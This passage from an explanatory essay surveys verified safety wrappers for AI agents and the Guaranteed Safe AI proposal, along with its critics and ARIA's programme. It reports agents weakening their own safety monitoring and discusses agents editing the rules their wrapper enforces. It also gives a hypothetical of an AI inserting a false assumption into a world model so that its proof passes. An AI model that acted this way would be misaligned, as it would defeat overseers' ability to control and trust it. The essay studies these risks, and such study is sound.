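Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Four exact checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with new random seeds. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

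The checks helped because the benchmark's airline cancellation tool carries out any well-formed command, even one the policy forbids, and reports no error. Of GPT-4o-mini's failures, 78% were silent in this way. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and so fails the task, whereas blocking it gives the agent a chance to do the right thing. In the benchmark's shop, the tools already refuse forbidden commands, and similar checks brought no benefit.

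Exact checks can still be wrong. A check on baggage fees blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, the agent's calls were repeatedly and correctly blocked, and it never found another way to finish.

Soteria's results show both effects. The table compares two models with and without the wrapper.

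| Model and benchmark | Without Soteria: completed | Without Soteria: completed with no breach | With Soteria: completed with no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, file tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shop | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
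| Claude Haiku 4.5, file tasks | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |

On customer service tasks, both models completed more tasks with the wrapper, even when breaches were not counted as failures. On file tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, they completed fewer tasks overall but more without a breach. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a breach does. A forbidden cancellation may leave a customer without their holiday, but a file that the agent wrote correctly and did not read back is probably fine. In customer service, Soteria also makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents.

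### Agents with authority over their own safeguards

All these guarantees assume that the agent cannot change the wrapper. Sistla and colleagues state this explicitly: their attacker may know every rule but cannot alter or bypass the monitor. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that answers complaints and has no access to the company's servers. It is harder to justify for agents that administer computer systems, since they may need to change permissions, restart services and edit configuration files. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

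Tether's policy blocks changes to protected system files. It also blocks any attempt to gain administrator rights once an agent has read sensitive or untrusted data. Rules like these help only if the list of protected files includes everything the wrapper depends on. A pipeline like Mondl and colleagues' generates its rules from the policy document and the agent's own instructions, so the list must include both. An agent that can edit them can change what the next version of the wrapper permits, and Cedar's tools would accept the new rules as long as they were well formed and consistent.

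## The proposal to prove safety against a model of the world

A verified wrapper controls what an agent sends, but many ethical constraints concern what happens afterwards. Whether a letter harms a customer depends on what the customer believes and does after reading it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a model of the world so that proofs can cover such consequences.

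In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the model to check the system or its output against the specification, and issues a certificate, which may be a formal proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier has to approve each output before it can affect the world.

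A shield does this on a small scale, using a Markov decision process as its world model and a limit on falls as its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues extend the idea to household robots, medical diagnosis and plans to stabilise the climate. The AI can remain a black box, so nobody has to list its options or analyse its weights. The world model's predictions would replace the violation labels that people or learned judges supply in other systems.

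### How much each part can guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
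| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 4: logical rules in which neural networks interpret some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Under the proposal, a guarantee is strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or higher. The filter for card numbers needs no world model, because its rule concerns only the text. A level 4 specification has the same weakness as a monitor with a learned judge.

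People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of ways a person might behave, without assigning them probabilities. The proof then has to hold for all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what the person really does, but fewer outputs will pass.

The world model may be wrong, and small errors at each step add up over a long run, as they do when a finite table replaces a network. Dalrymple and colleagues would weaken the guarantee to allow for this, but that requires someone to establish the error rate.

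Dalrymple and colleagues give two further answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. But a certificate has to cover every path, not only the one working path that a harmful plan needs. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps critics find mistakes, but the assumptions can still be false.

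### Letting AI write the models and proofs

Writing all this by hand would take experts an enormous amount of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of it. Language models could write the world model as a program that includes chance events, and experts would then audit the program. Language models could also propose specifications and look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

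The paper describes a training loop for producing the proofs. One model translates mathematical statements from the literature into a formal language, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the successes. The prover would be given only mathematics and computer science, which would limit what it could do if it had harmful aims. People would not have to trust it or read its proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can verify them.

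### Stronger claims about provable safety

A year earlier, two of the paper's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They call mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. They write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Under their proposal, DNA synthesis machines, drones and the chips in data centres would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect that the most powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. Instead, AI would turn what networks have learned into ordinary code that comes with its own proof.

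The 2024 proposal is more modest. It accepts bounds on probability as well as absolute proofs, allows an unverified network whose output the verifier checks, and recommends testing alongside formal methods. In both papers, people decide what the specification should require, with help from AI.

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that neither version will give strong guarantees against serious AI threats in the near term. The argument's premise is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only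 about a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis.

Dickson also argues that nobody can build models detailed enough to cover the harms in question. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus may take years to show its effects. The model would also need data on the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a chatbot's answer can reach anybody and the modellers would not know whose minds to include.

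The last premise concerns physical devices. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a valid proof that it cannot make dangerous DNA. The buyer cannot tell from the proof whether this particular machine matches the description, since it may have a manufacturing fault or a hidden backdoor. Somebody would have to inspect the machine repeatedly, and users of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect the hardware at all.

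One commenter on the post found its criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, but objected that it treats the 2024 proposal as essentially the same. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' near-term examples is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulated body. Omohundro has since described a stricter machine that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board. Such lists make the problem tractable, as the aircraft's list of plans did. But the commenter is only partly right, because the 2024 paper also proposes an agent that keeps any sequence's risk of harmful applications below a set limit. Dickson's doubts about modelling apply fully to that agent.

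Martínez Suñé objected that the proposal requires a proven limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that a proven limit of even 1% on the chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is of little interest when attackers are trying to misuse the machine. A small risk per attempt becomes a large overall risk if an attacker keeps trying.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that an imprecise model can still support a proof if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, biologists could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect them. The check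 would also reject some useful gene therapies. It requires far less than simulating a human body, but biologists would have to predict every interaction correctly. It also would not cover DNA that harms people without infecting them, such as instructions for making a toxin.

Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a device, but accepts that buyers would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. This answers Dickson only if someone can establish that trust.

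Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme just moves the problem into the world model. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He has a bet with Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the paper, on whether formal proof can produce locks that nobody can open illegitimately. They expect to settle it in 2027.

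### Certifying that medical advice does no harm

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant what to take for a sore knee, and it suggests ibuprofen. The drug is safe for most people at normal doses, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. A proof that this advice does no harm would need a world model that includes the drug's effects, the man's illnesses and other medicines, and what he will do with the advice. He might double the dose, or cancel an appointment because the pain has gone.

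One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a medical diagnosis agent with a world model of the human body and its environment. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

If the man has not mentioned warfarin, the model can handle the gap in two ways. It can cover every patient who might have sent the message. Ibuprofen then fails, and so does almost every other drug, because somebody is allergic to it. Even "see a doctor" may fail, since an infection could spread while somebody waits for an appointment. The guarantee is sound, but the assistant can say almost nothing. Alternatively, the model can assign probabilities to these patients, and ibuprofen can then be certified as safe enough on average. This requires data about the patients, and the certificate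 can be correct even if this man bleeds.

The specification has to define harm and a baseline for comparing outcomes. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan of a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose a woman with chest pain would wait two days before seeking help if the assistant did not reply. Telling her to wait one day lowers her risk compared with no reply, so the advice passes, although she should call an ambulance. Using the best possible advice as the baseline would rule this out, but would bring back the problem of finding the best of all possible replies.

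Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them. An assistant that has to keep hospital admissions low, for instance, might discourage people from going to hospital. They also consider a rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful, but verifying compliance would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

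Indirect effects are a further difficulty. In the discussion of Dickson's post, a programmer points out that proving what a program does is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. A series of ordinary queries might trigger an undiscovered bug in a database somewhere on the internet, and nobody can write all such bugs into a specification. The same problem arises when a patient passes medical advice on to a friend with a different illness.

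Engineers could prove something narrower. They could make the assistant enter each recommendation in a form with fields for the drug and dose, then prove that no recommendation exceeds the maximum dose in a reference table or conflicts with a medicine in the patient's record. The proof would depend on the table and the record, and it would not cover remarks outside the form. Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

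### A change of course at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on such guarantees.

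ARIA then stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the specialised AI to tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot contain a model that anyone can run without one, but verified software can make the model's targets harder to attack. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA is now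 funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

ARIA's stated reasons for the new focus are the pace of AI and international politics, not Dickson's objections, but those objections have less force in the new area. Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall as a demonstration. A firewall's surroundings are mostly other software, and engineers can specify which connections it should allow much more easily than they can specify harmless advice.

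### What AI-written proofs change

The amount of work a proof takes used to be a major objection. Tegmark and Omohundro call the human work of verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, a "gargantuan effort". AI can now write large machine-checked proofs, so a proof's length is much less of an obstacle. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but thought that major help against serious threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for verified software.

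The harder objections concern the model and the specification. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit them carefully. A proof checker cannot test whether a drug is harmless to people with kidney disease, or whether a definition of harm matches what patients mean by it.

Suppose an AI has to prove that its medical advice is safe, but it can also edit the world model. It could add the assumption that no patient takes warfarin, and the checker would accept the proof. Ammann therefore wants AI to assist the experts who write world models, not replace them.

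AI can still improve these parts, for example by finding an imaginary patient whom the specification counts as unharmed but any doctor would consider harmed. Such a case exposes a mistake, though failing to find one does not show that the specification is right. AI can also propose better models of the body, but researchers have to test them on real patients, and a faster prover does not make side effects appear sooner.
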